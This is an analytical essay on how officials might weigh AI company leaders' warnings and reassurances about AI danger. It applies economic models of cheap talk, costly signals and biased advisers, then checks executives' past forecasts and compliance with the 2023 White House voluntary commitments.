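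Another point in the AI executives' favour is that most heads of large technology companies play down the danger. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. If talk of extinction helped sell AI or win favourable rules, these companies would have good reason to use it too. This argument is good but not decisive, because Amazon and Microsoft make most of their money from other things, and a company that depends on its frontier models has more to gain from rules about them.

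Warnings have also hurt the companies, and a company that only wanted attention could have found a safer way to get it. Axios traces the government's new role as gatekeeper to Anthropic's own disclosure about Claude Mythos, and Anthropic was then the first company to have a model restricted.

In Axios' *Expert survey*, carried out with Generation Lab and Syracuse University, 56% of computer science professors described corporate leaders as somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for AI regulation, even though 72% were optimistic about how AI would turn out. The researchers emailed an online questionnaire between 25 and 30 October 2023, and 216 professors replied, from 67 of the top 100 American programmes. But computer science professors have no special knowledge of executives' motives, and the question did not distinguish between companies. No later survey seems to have repeated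 it. The survey by Grace and colleagues is newer, but it measured beliefs about the risk, not trust in the people who warn of it.

### Reasons to reassure

Executives who play the danger down have interests too. Nvidia earns its money when AI companies build more data centres and fill them with chips, so a slowdown would threaten its sales. Huang calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. He may be right, but he would have strong reasons to say it even if he were wrong. Many investors are in a similar position. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market's value now depends on expectations about AI.

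Meta's interest comes partly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For years these were the centre of its AI strategy. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, and Ball notes that users can often strip out its safeguards at little cost. Rules that made developers monitor misuse or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore be much harder on Meta than on a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Zuckerberg seems to have been thinking about regulation as early as 2014. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting that year at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, partly because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

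The test of consistency should apply to Zuckerberg as it does to Amodei. In 2016, long before anyone had proposed a law on frontier models, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, so he has probably believed for years that the danger is exaggerated.

Liability gives every company a reason to be careful about what it says. If an AI system causes a serious accident, the victims' lawyers will want to show that the company could have foreseen it, and a chief executive's essay predicting that kind of accident would help them. An executive who has always said the product is safe gives them less to quote. But courts can also hold a manufacturer responsible for failing to warn about a known danger. Liability can also make regulation attractive if, as under Ball's plan, companies that accepted oversight by government-approved private bodies would gain protection from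 lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

Optimists about AI have lately had better access to government. Trump has called talk of AI's risk to humanity a "HOAX" that helps China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down. Nvidia needs the administration's permission to sell its best chips in China, so Huang has a particular reason to stay on good terms with it. But warning of danger has not shut anyone out completely. Amodei attended the White House lunch in September with Huang and Zuckerberg, less than three weeks after calling for a slowdown.

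## When does a statement by an interested party tell you anything?

Amodei and Huang both stand to gain if officials believe them, but either could still be right. When a used-car dealer says a car is reliable, a buyer has to ask how much more likely the dealer would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants, managers and political advisers in mind, and most, but not all, of their results apply to AI executives.

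### How far a warning should move an official

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI models will be seriously dangerous, and a chief executive then warns that it will be. Suppose there is a 90% chance he would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it were not. Out of 100 such situations, 20 would be dangerous, and he would warn in 18 of them. The other 80 would be safe, and he would warn in 48. Only 18 of his 66 warnings would be correct, so the warning should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

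Now suppose the company does something expensive, such as shelving a finished model, and would do this with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The company would act in 10 of the 20 dangerous situations and 4 of the 80 safe ones, so the official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real should rise to 10 in 14, or about 71%.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the warning and 10 for the act. It does not matter that the warning is more common. Reassurance works the same way. If another executive would call the models safe with probability 0.9 when they are and 0.6 when they are not, his statement should lower the estimate from 20% to about 14%. An official who ignores either executive for being an interested party is assuming a ratio of exactly 1, which is a strong assumption.

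### Cheap talk

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses little or nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it, but it can still be informative.

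The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the true level of danger is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the executive knows θ. After hearing from the executive, the official chooses the strictness of the rules, a. The official wants a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The executive loses (a − θ − b)², so he wants rules that are stricter than the official's ideal by b, his bias. If b is 0.05 and the danger is 0.40, the official wants a strictness of 0.40 and the executive wants 0.45. The results below also apply to an executive who wants laxer rules, with the direction of the bias reversed.

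The executive cannot credibly report the exact level of danger, θ. If the official believed him, the executive would add 0.05 to the number. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would lead the executive to add more. But he can credibly say which of a few broad categories the danger falls in. To exaggerate, he would have to name the next category up, and for most values of θ that would produce rules stricter than even he wants.

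This works only if the categories are the right size. The official responds to each category by choosing its midpoint. An executive who finds the danger on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between their midpoints, or he would misreport cases near the boundary. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) sets out the algebra, which makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

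With b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the executive can use at most three. The three categories have widths of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. The official responds with a strictness of 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. At the lower boundary, the danger is about 0.13 and the executive would like a strictness of about 0.18, which is halfway between 1/15 and 3/10.

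With only two categories, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b. As b grows, the lower category shrinks, and when b reaches 1/4 it disappears. The executive would then give the more alarming message regardless of what he knew, and the official would learn nothing.

| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Official's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 10% |
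| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 19% |
| 1/9 | 2 | 5/18 | 40% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

Vague statements can be quite informative, though they have to become vaguer as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's. A statement that only places the danger in one of three categories still removes about four-fifths of the official's expected loss. Statements are also vaguer in the direction the speaker favours. When an executive who wants strict rules says that the danger is low, he places it in the bottom 2/15 of the scale, but his strongest warning covers more than half of the scale. An executive who wants lax rules does the reverse, giving precise warnings and vague reassurances.

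If officials ignore everything executives say, executives have no reason to choose their words carefully, and officials are then right to ignore them. Theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that cheap talk also fails when the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. If Huang would oppose new laws however dangerous AI was, his opposition does not help officials judge the danger. The same goes for the support of an executive who would want a law even if his models were harmless.

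An interested party's comparisons can sometimes be informative even when his general claims are not credible. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and cares only whether the customer buys one of them. He cannot credibly say that both are excellent, but he has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive who wants officials to worry about AI in general may be fairly trustworthy on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more urgent problem. This works only if he does not mind which one they worry about, and he might mind if his company sold security software.

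A speaker's bias can also change with public information. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who always wants a somewhat larger factory than headquarters does, and a much larger one when demand looks strong. A public forecast of strong demand therefore makes her less believable about local suppliers, even though the forecast isn't about suppliers. Similarly, a study predicting huge profits from AI could make a company's safety assurances less credible, because a delay would now cost it more.

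### Acts that cost something

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. Less productive workers are worth 1 to him and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers only 1/2, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gets without studying, so he doesn't study. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does. The employer can now tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

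A costly signal is informative only if it would be too great a sacrifice for someone who does not mean it. If studying were equally hard for strong and weak job applicants, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. When a company makes a sacrifice, officials should therefore ask whether it would have been a bigger sacrifice for a company that did not believe its own warning.

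The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. The company gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before other companies built something similar. This meant giving up sales, which a company has more reason to do if it thinks its model could cause a disaster for which it would be blamed. The decision is therefore a reasonably good signal that Anthropic believed the model was dangerous. But it also brought Anthropic enormous publicity, which the company would have received whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio was probably well below the 10 in the invented example.

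In October 2023, researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divided costly signals in AI into four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** money spent at the start, for example on testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** costs that continue into the future, such as repeated inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** costs paid at the start that the company may later recover, such as the work of making a model easier to interpret.

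When Altman promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into OpenAI, he only made it harder for himself to back out. Once such evaluators are at work, as they are at Anthropic, the company runs a continuing risk that they will find something embarrassing. The researchers also caution that companies may see these burdens differently from governments. An official could easily be impressed by a sacrifice that the company barely noticed.

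### Statements against interest

Sometimes a statement is credible because it harms the speaker. American courts generally exclude hearsay, but they can admit what an absent witness once said if it was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have said it only if he believed it. The same reasoning applies to company statements. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to have invented the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's candour, because Hugging Face could have disclosed the attack itself.

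It is harder to tell whether a request for regulation goes against the speaker's interest. A speed limit on Anthropic alone would clearly go against the company's interest, but the one Amodei wants would also bind its competitors.

A speaker's interest is easy to misjudge. The CSET researchers praised Anthropic for holding back the first version of Claude until another company had released something similar, and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. One of them, Helen Toner, was then on OpenAI's board, so her praise for a competitor looks like a statement against interest. But she may have felt much less loyalty to OpenAI's management than her position suggested, since she and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman the following month.

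### What silence means

In the cheap-talk model, the executive can say anything. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, perhaps because the listener can check whatever they disclose.

Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest, and each can publish its score or keep quiet. If all of them kept quiet, officials would assume each had the average score, 5.5. The companies with 6 or more would gain by publishing. Officials would then know that the silent companies averaged 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The average of the rest would fall to 2, and the company with 3 would publish, followed by the company with 2. Only the worst company would stay silent, and officials would know that its score was 1.

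This "unravelling" depends on officials knowing that the company has a score, and on the company being able to prove it. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) adds that the proof has to support what the speaker wants officials to believe. In AI, danger is much easier to prove than safety. A company can show that a model is capable of breaking into a bank by having it break into a test copy of one. If the model fails, it may still be capable, because the testers may have given it the wrong instructions. So an executive who wants to alarm officials can often prove his point, and they should be suspicious if he warns of an ability but never demonstrates it. An executive who wants to reassure them usually has no such proof to offer, so officials can infer less from its absence.

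*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say in public, estimates that 62% acknowledge no AI risks. Even companies that experts considered extremely vulnerable to particular risks did not mention 77% of those risks. Many of these companies have probably never assessed the risks or been pressed to discuss them, so officials cannot assume that they are hiding the worst, as they could if unravelling worked perfectly. The developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks. Officials know that these companies test their models, so they would have good reason to worry if one published the results of cyberattack tests for three models in a row and left them out for the fourth.

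Most real statements fall between the two extremes, since lying is possible but may have bad consequences for the speaker. Navin Kartik analyses these intermediate cases in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In such models, speakers exaggerate somewhat and sensible listeners discount what they hear. An executive who misleads investors in a share prospectus, or lies to Congress, risks a lawsuit or prosecution. He risks much less with a post on X, so officials should discount the same sentence more heavily there.

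### Two biased advisers

An official who cannot get the whole truth from one biased expert might ask a second. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) extend the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the true state and speak publicly, one after the other. They find that whether the second expert helps depends on the direction of his bias.

Krishna and Morgan prove that adding an equally or more biased expert on the same side never helps. For example, suppose one expert has a bias of 1/40 and another has a bias of 1/9 in the same direction. The decision maker's expected loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the first and 0.0332 if she consults only the second. If she consults both and each knows about the other, the lowest expected loss she can achieve while using both experts' advice is 0.0247, about three times the loss from consulting the first alone. The first expert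 can exaggerate slightly without fear of correction, because the second also prefers the higher number.

Experts who lean in opposite directions always help, unless both are extreme. Suppose the first wants laxer rules than the official and the second wants them stricter by 1/4. Alone, the second expert would tell the official nothing. But if the second can respond to the first, the official can learn the exact level of danger whenever it is below 1/2. She accepts the first expert's number unless the second gives one at least 1/2 higher, in which case she accepts the second's. If the first has told the truth, the second gains nothing by objecting, because raising the number by 1/2 would make the rules as much too strict for him as they are now too lax. If the first has understated the danger, the second gains by objecting, and the first ends up with much stricter rules than if he had been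 honest. *A model of expertise* (2001) shows that allowing rebuttals can lead experts to reveal the whole truth.

On this account, officials would learn more from hearing Amodei and Huang together than from hearing Amodei and Altman. But in Krishna and Morgan's model both experts know the truth, whereas Huang has not seen all of Anthropic's test results. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica similarly conclude that competing persuaders are certain to reveal at least as much as colluding ones only if each could, on his own, supply what the others leave out. Musk's proposal that competitors examine each other's models before release would come closer to meeting this condition. A competitor would profit from a delay, so it would have reason to point out a danger that the developer had played down. But it might go easy on the developer in the hope of similar treatment later.

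Another argument for opposed advisers is that they have more reason to look for evidence. In *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), an investigator's reward depends on the decision that follows. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged and earn nothing, so he has little reason to look for both. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning, will search harder. AI policy has many people on both sides, but those with the best access to the models mostly work for the companies that sell them.

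*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a decision maker who can commit in advance to how she will respond to advice may do better with two experts who have the same bias than with two who have opposite biases. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader with one adviser who is loyal but less informed and another who is better informed but more biased. A government that hears from both its own testers and a frontier developer is in much the same position. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do better to stop consulting the loyal one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she should drop the informed adviser instead.

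### An adviser who speaks against type

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a decision maker can sensibly prefer an adviser who shares her own leanings. The invented numbers from earlier help to explain why this need not mean hearing only what she wants to hear. One executive usually warns, with probability 0.9 if the models are dangerous and 0.6 if they are safe. The other usually reassures, with probability 0.9 if the models are safe and 0.6 if they are dangerous. Each gives the opposite message the rest of the time.

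| | Habitual warner | Habitual reassurer |
|---|---|---|
| He warns of danger | 20% rises to 27% | 20% rises to 50% |
| He says the models are safe | 20% falls to 6% | 20% falls to 14% |

Suppose an official dislikes regulation and would act only if she thought the chance of serious danger was above 40%. Nothing the habitual warner says can raise her estimate that high, so she has no reason to ask him, but a warning from the habitual reassurer would change her mind. An official who already has strict rules, and would relax them only if she thought the chance was below 10%, should listen to the habitual warner, since only a reassurance from him could persuade her.

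*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a mistake in time. In AI, a request from Huang or Zuckerberg that the government block a release would deserve far more attention than another essay from Amodei. Similarly, the Trump administration was an unlikely government to restrict AI models, so its restrictions on two companies' models suggest that officials had seen something quite alarming. But consulting a like-minded adviser helps only if he would speak up when he saw a problem. An official who listens only to Huang will never find out that she is wrong if he would say the same thing in every circumstance.

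### Where the models strain

All of these calculations require the size of the speaker's bias, or at least its direction, and people dispute even the direction for AI executives. Some critics think Amodei wants stricter rules than the public needs, and others think he wants weaker ones than Congress would otherwise pass. Officials should trust him most when he plays down a danger if the first view is right, and when he insists on one if the second is. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener is unsure whether the speaker is biased at all. An unbiased speaker can then report low values exactly, because someone who wanted to exaggerate would not imitate him. This works only if everyone knows which way a biased speaker would lean. If he might lean either way, the listener has reason to doubt low reports too.

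A chief executive's public essay also reaches officials, investors, customers and recruits at once, and they may want to hear different things. This can make him more honest. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, show that a speaker who has nothing credible to say to either of two listeners in private may still be credible when he addresses both in public. For example, an executive who exaggerates the danger to impress officials may frighten off customers, a risk he would not run in a private meeting. But if a warning impresses both officials and investors, he has reason to exaggerate to both. Nobody outside the company knows how much weight he gives to each audience.

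These models assume that speakers know the truth and decide how much of it to tell, but people often come to believe what suits them. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of people negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, as plaintiff and defendant. When they learned their roles before reading the case file, which was the same for both, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Those who already had a side seem to have read the evidence in that side's favour, without intending to deceive anyone.

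Chief executives have had years to interpret the evidence in ways that suit them. Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because it would happen without him anyway. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for someone who wants to build it. Huang's view that safety and innovation never conflict is convenient too. Costly signals are of limited help here, because a sacrifice shows that an executive believes his warning, not that the warning is correct. An official convinced that an executive is sincere still has to ask whether the executive would have believed the same thing if the facts had been different.

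But interests do not explain every disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into the separate points on which people differ. It compares Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses the danger, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. They disagree partly about whether arguments about extinction make testable claims. Andreessen's strict standard of evidence serves his interests as an investor in AI companies, but many scientists without those investments would share it.

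Finally, rivals who agree may all be responding to the same interest. If three executives each give a warning with a ratio of 1.5, and their reasons for speaking are independent, the official's estimate should rise from 20% to 46%. If all three warn because the same law would benefit them, the second and third warnings add nothing and the estimate should stay at 27%. The right estimate for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis is probably somewhere in between, because they compete with one another but would all gain from rules that kept any one of them from racing ahead. Their joint signatures on the extinction statement of May 2023 are therefore weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which opens with that statement, also lists Geoffrey Hinton among those who signed. Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google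 earlier that month to speak freely about the danger, so his signature should count for more than a fourth chief executive's would.

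## Have AI executives' predictions and promises held up?

An official deciding how far to believe Amodei or Altman can check how their past predictions and promises turned out. The predictions show how well they understand where the technology is going, and the promises show whether their companies do what they say. An executive could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Ninety percent of the code

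Amodei's most famous forecast is also one of the easiest to check. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The first deadline fell in September 2025 at the latest, and the second in March 2026.

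He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and on that reading he was badly wrong. Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of Microsoft's code. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal Science that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The study's data end around the time of the forecast, so the share was roughly 29% at the start and would have had to triple in six months for the forecast to come true.

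The kinder reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed the forecast on that basis a little over seven months after he made it. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers accepted into the company's shared software ("merged"). Anthropic has since published its own numbers, first in *When AI builds itself* and then in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. The source used here for the prospectus figure is Montoro (2026), *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*.

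| Date | Months after the forecast | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70–90% | Fortune |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | Montoro |

The forecast came true at Anthropic, but about a year late. The rows do not all measure quite the same thing, since the prospectus counts "contributions" without defining them, but the trend is clear enough. Redwood, which was sceptical of the forecast, had guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months, which was probably also a little too optimistic.

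Amodei's miss is only modest evidence against him as a forecaster, since it concerns a single question. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong on about a third of such predictions. On that reading, Amodei gave a 35% chance to what actually happened, and someone who had given it 80% would have done better by a factor of about 2.3.

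His later comments are more troubling. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, he narrowed the claim to "on many teams", but the press mostly reported his first answer. Redwood points out that he had reasons to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. It trusts precise claims in Anthropic's formal safety reports far more than his offhand remarks. That seems right, and precise claims in a prospectus should also carry far more weight than offhand remarks.

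Knowing that AI writes 90% of a company's code also doesn't tell an official how much faster the company is working. Six months after the forecast, Amodei complained that people thought it false because Anthropic had not dismissed 90% of its engineers. The engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives a more useful number, the company's statement in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Measures of output vary even more. Anthropic says that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the prospectus says that the average per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that jump may be real, but a few very heavy users can pull up an average without changing what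 a typical engineer does.

### Nine forecasts

The table below adds eight forecasts. All nine have a deadline or something close to one, and they come from people who warn of AI's dangers as well as people who play them down.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI may be able to supply the missing steps of a biological attack | July 2026 | Companies could no longer rule it out from May 2025 |
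| Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Huang, March 2024 | AI does well on every test made for people | March 2029 | Open, and likely |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly met, mostly in software |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI can do the work of a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Partly met |
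| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs from his company Isomorphic in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed; in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; true at Anthropic a year later |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open; US unemployment is far below 10% |
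| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that produce new insights | End of 2026 | Met |

Altman's last forecast has held up well. AI systems were already solving minor open problems in mathematics at the start of 2026, and by the autumn they had settled some of the field's most famous problems. Hassabis, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, was wrong about his own company's drugs. A mathematical proof needs only a computer and someone to check it, whereas a drug has to go through laboratory work, animal tests and regulators. The executives seem to be better at predicting what a model can do than at predicting its effects on the rest of the world, and the jobs forecast is about those effects.

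Reassurances are harder to check, because people who think that nothing much will happen rarely give a date, but two were specific enough. In May 2025 Huang, whose company would have borne the cost of stricter checks, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", meaning smuggling of Nvidia's restricted chips to China. Journalists had already reported such smuggling, and that December the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of the chips. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could explain this.

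### Who picks the quotations

Every list like this depends on who made it. Chief executives give dozens of interviews a year, and people remember the forecasts that were startling or turned out to be embarrassing. If an executive makes fifty forecasts and gets thirty right, a critic can list ten misses and an admirer ten hits, both quoting accurately. People also drop the hedges when they repeat a forecast. Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and much of the press reported this as a prediction that it would.

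One remedy is to check every forecast made on a single occasion. Amodei made four forecasts with dates at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. The first, and the only one to become famous, was that AI would write 90% of code, which he got wrong. The second, which he hedged, was that AI would write essentially all code. This had not happened by March 2026, even at Anthropic. The third was that Anthropic's models might that year reach the company's third safety level, at which a model could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic applied the protections for that level in May 2025, saying that it could not rule the danger out. This counts as a hit, though an odd one, because his own company decided when the threshold had been reached. The fourth was that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four years",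 in which he had "70 or 80 percent confidence". That forecast comes due between March 2027 and March 2029.

An executive's own summary of his record is no substitute for checking his forecasts. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". But many of his forecasts are for only two to four years ahead, so an error of two years is large. He did volunteer that he would not have predicted how far AI's coding would get ahead of its other skills.

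Officials also have a reason not to judge wrong predictions too harshly. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism would discourage executives from making checkable predictions, and offered to praise those who continued to make them. Officials learn nothing from an executive who says only that AI will be "transformative", because the claim is too vague to be proved wrong.

### People with less at stake

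Independent forecasters do not sell AI, but they have often predicted the speed of progress less accurately than AI executives, especially in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022, and it got 50.3%.

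The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people. About half were specialists in AI or in other possible causes of catastrophe, and the rest were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

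Academic surveys show a similar lag. In 2022, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047. The thirteen-year shift was larger than one year of progress would explain, though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

Someone who always predicts rapid progress will beat cautious forecasters whenever progress is rapid, even without insight, so the executives' success in predicting rapid AI progress doesn't show that they know better. A better test is whether they can also predict where progress will be slow. Musk's record on self-driving cars suggests he cannot. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, and there were none. He has been just as optimistic about AI, where his predictions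 have been more accurate.

Independent experts can also expect too much of AI. In 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and not on others. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the error fits the pattern in the table, because the experts were predicting a practical effect rather than a test score.

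Officials should probably give executives' capability forecasts more weight than their commercial interests would suggest. When Amodei made a one-year forecast about code, planning for one to two years would have been about right. Planning around the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast of ten or more years would have been a serious mistake.

### From what models can do to how dangerous they are

None of this makes these executives good judges of risk. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two or three years AI might fill in the missing steps of a biological attack, enabling many more people to carry one out. This warning contains at least three claims: that models would acquire the knowledge, that people without training could use it, and that some of them would try.

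Amodei's forecast of what models would be able to do in biology has held up well. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, most of the 46 experts in biology and biosecurity thought that no model would match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030. An OpenAI model had already done so that April. The same experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model passed the test. So experts who don't sell AI models agreed with Amodei that the danger would grow, though they had expected the capability later than he did. But they also thought that safeguards on models, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the figure back down to 0.4%. The size of the danger could therefore remain in dispute even if Amodei is right about the capability.

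No such attack has happened, but that doesn't settle much either, because an annual risk of 1.5% would usually produce no attack in three years and the companies have added safeguards in the meantime. The 2022 tournament gives a more direct reason for caution. Its median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and its median AI specialist put it at 3%. The institute later found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

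Whether the government should be able to block a model depends on how well officials would use the power, what would be lost by delay and what other countries would do. Neither Amodei's record on code nor Huang's record on chips is evidence about any of these.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and publish reports on their abilities and limits. Nine other companies signed later, though xAI never did.

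Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

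On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30), then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, 13%. The companies whose chief executives warn most strongly scored highest, but not by much. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, which is well within the scorers' disagreements, and Anthropic beat Meta by four.

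Scores varied widely between commitments. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to market them. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists are too low to produce that average.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, examine their models.

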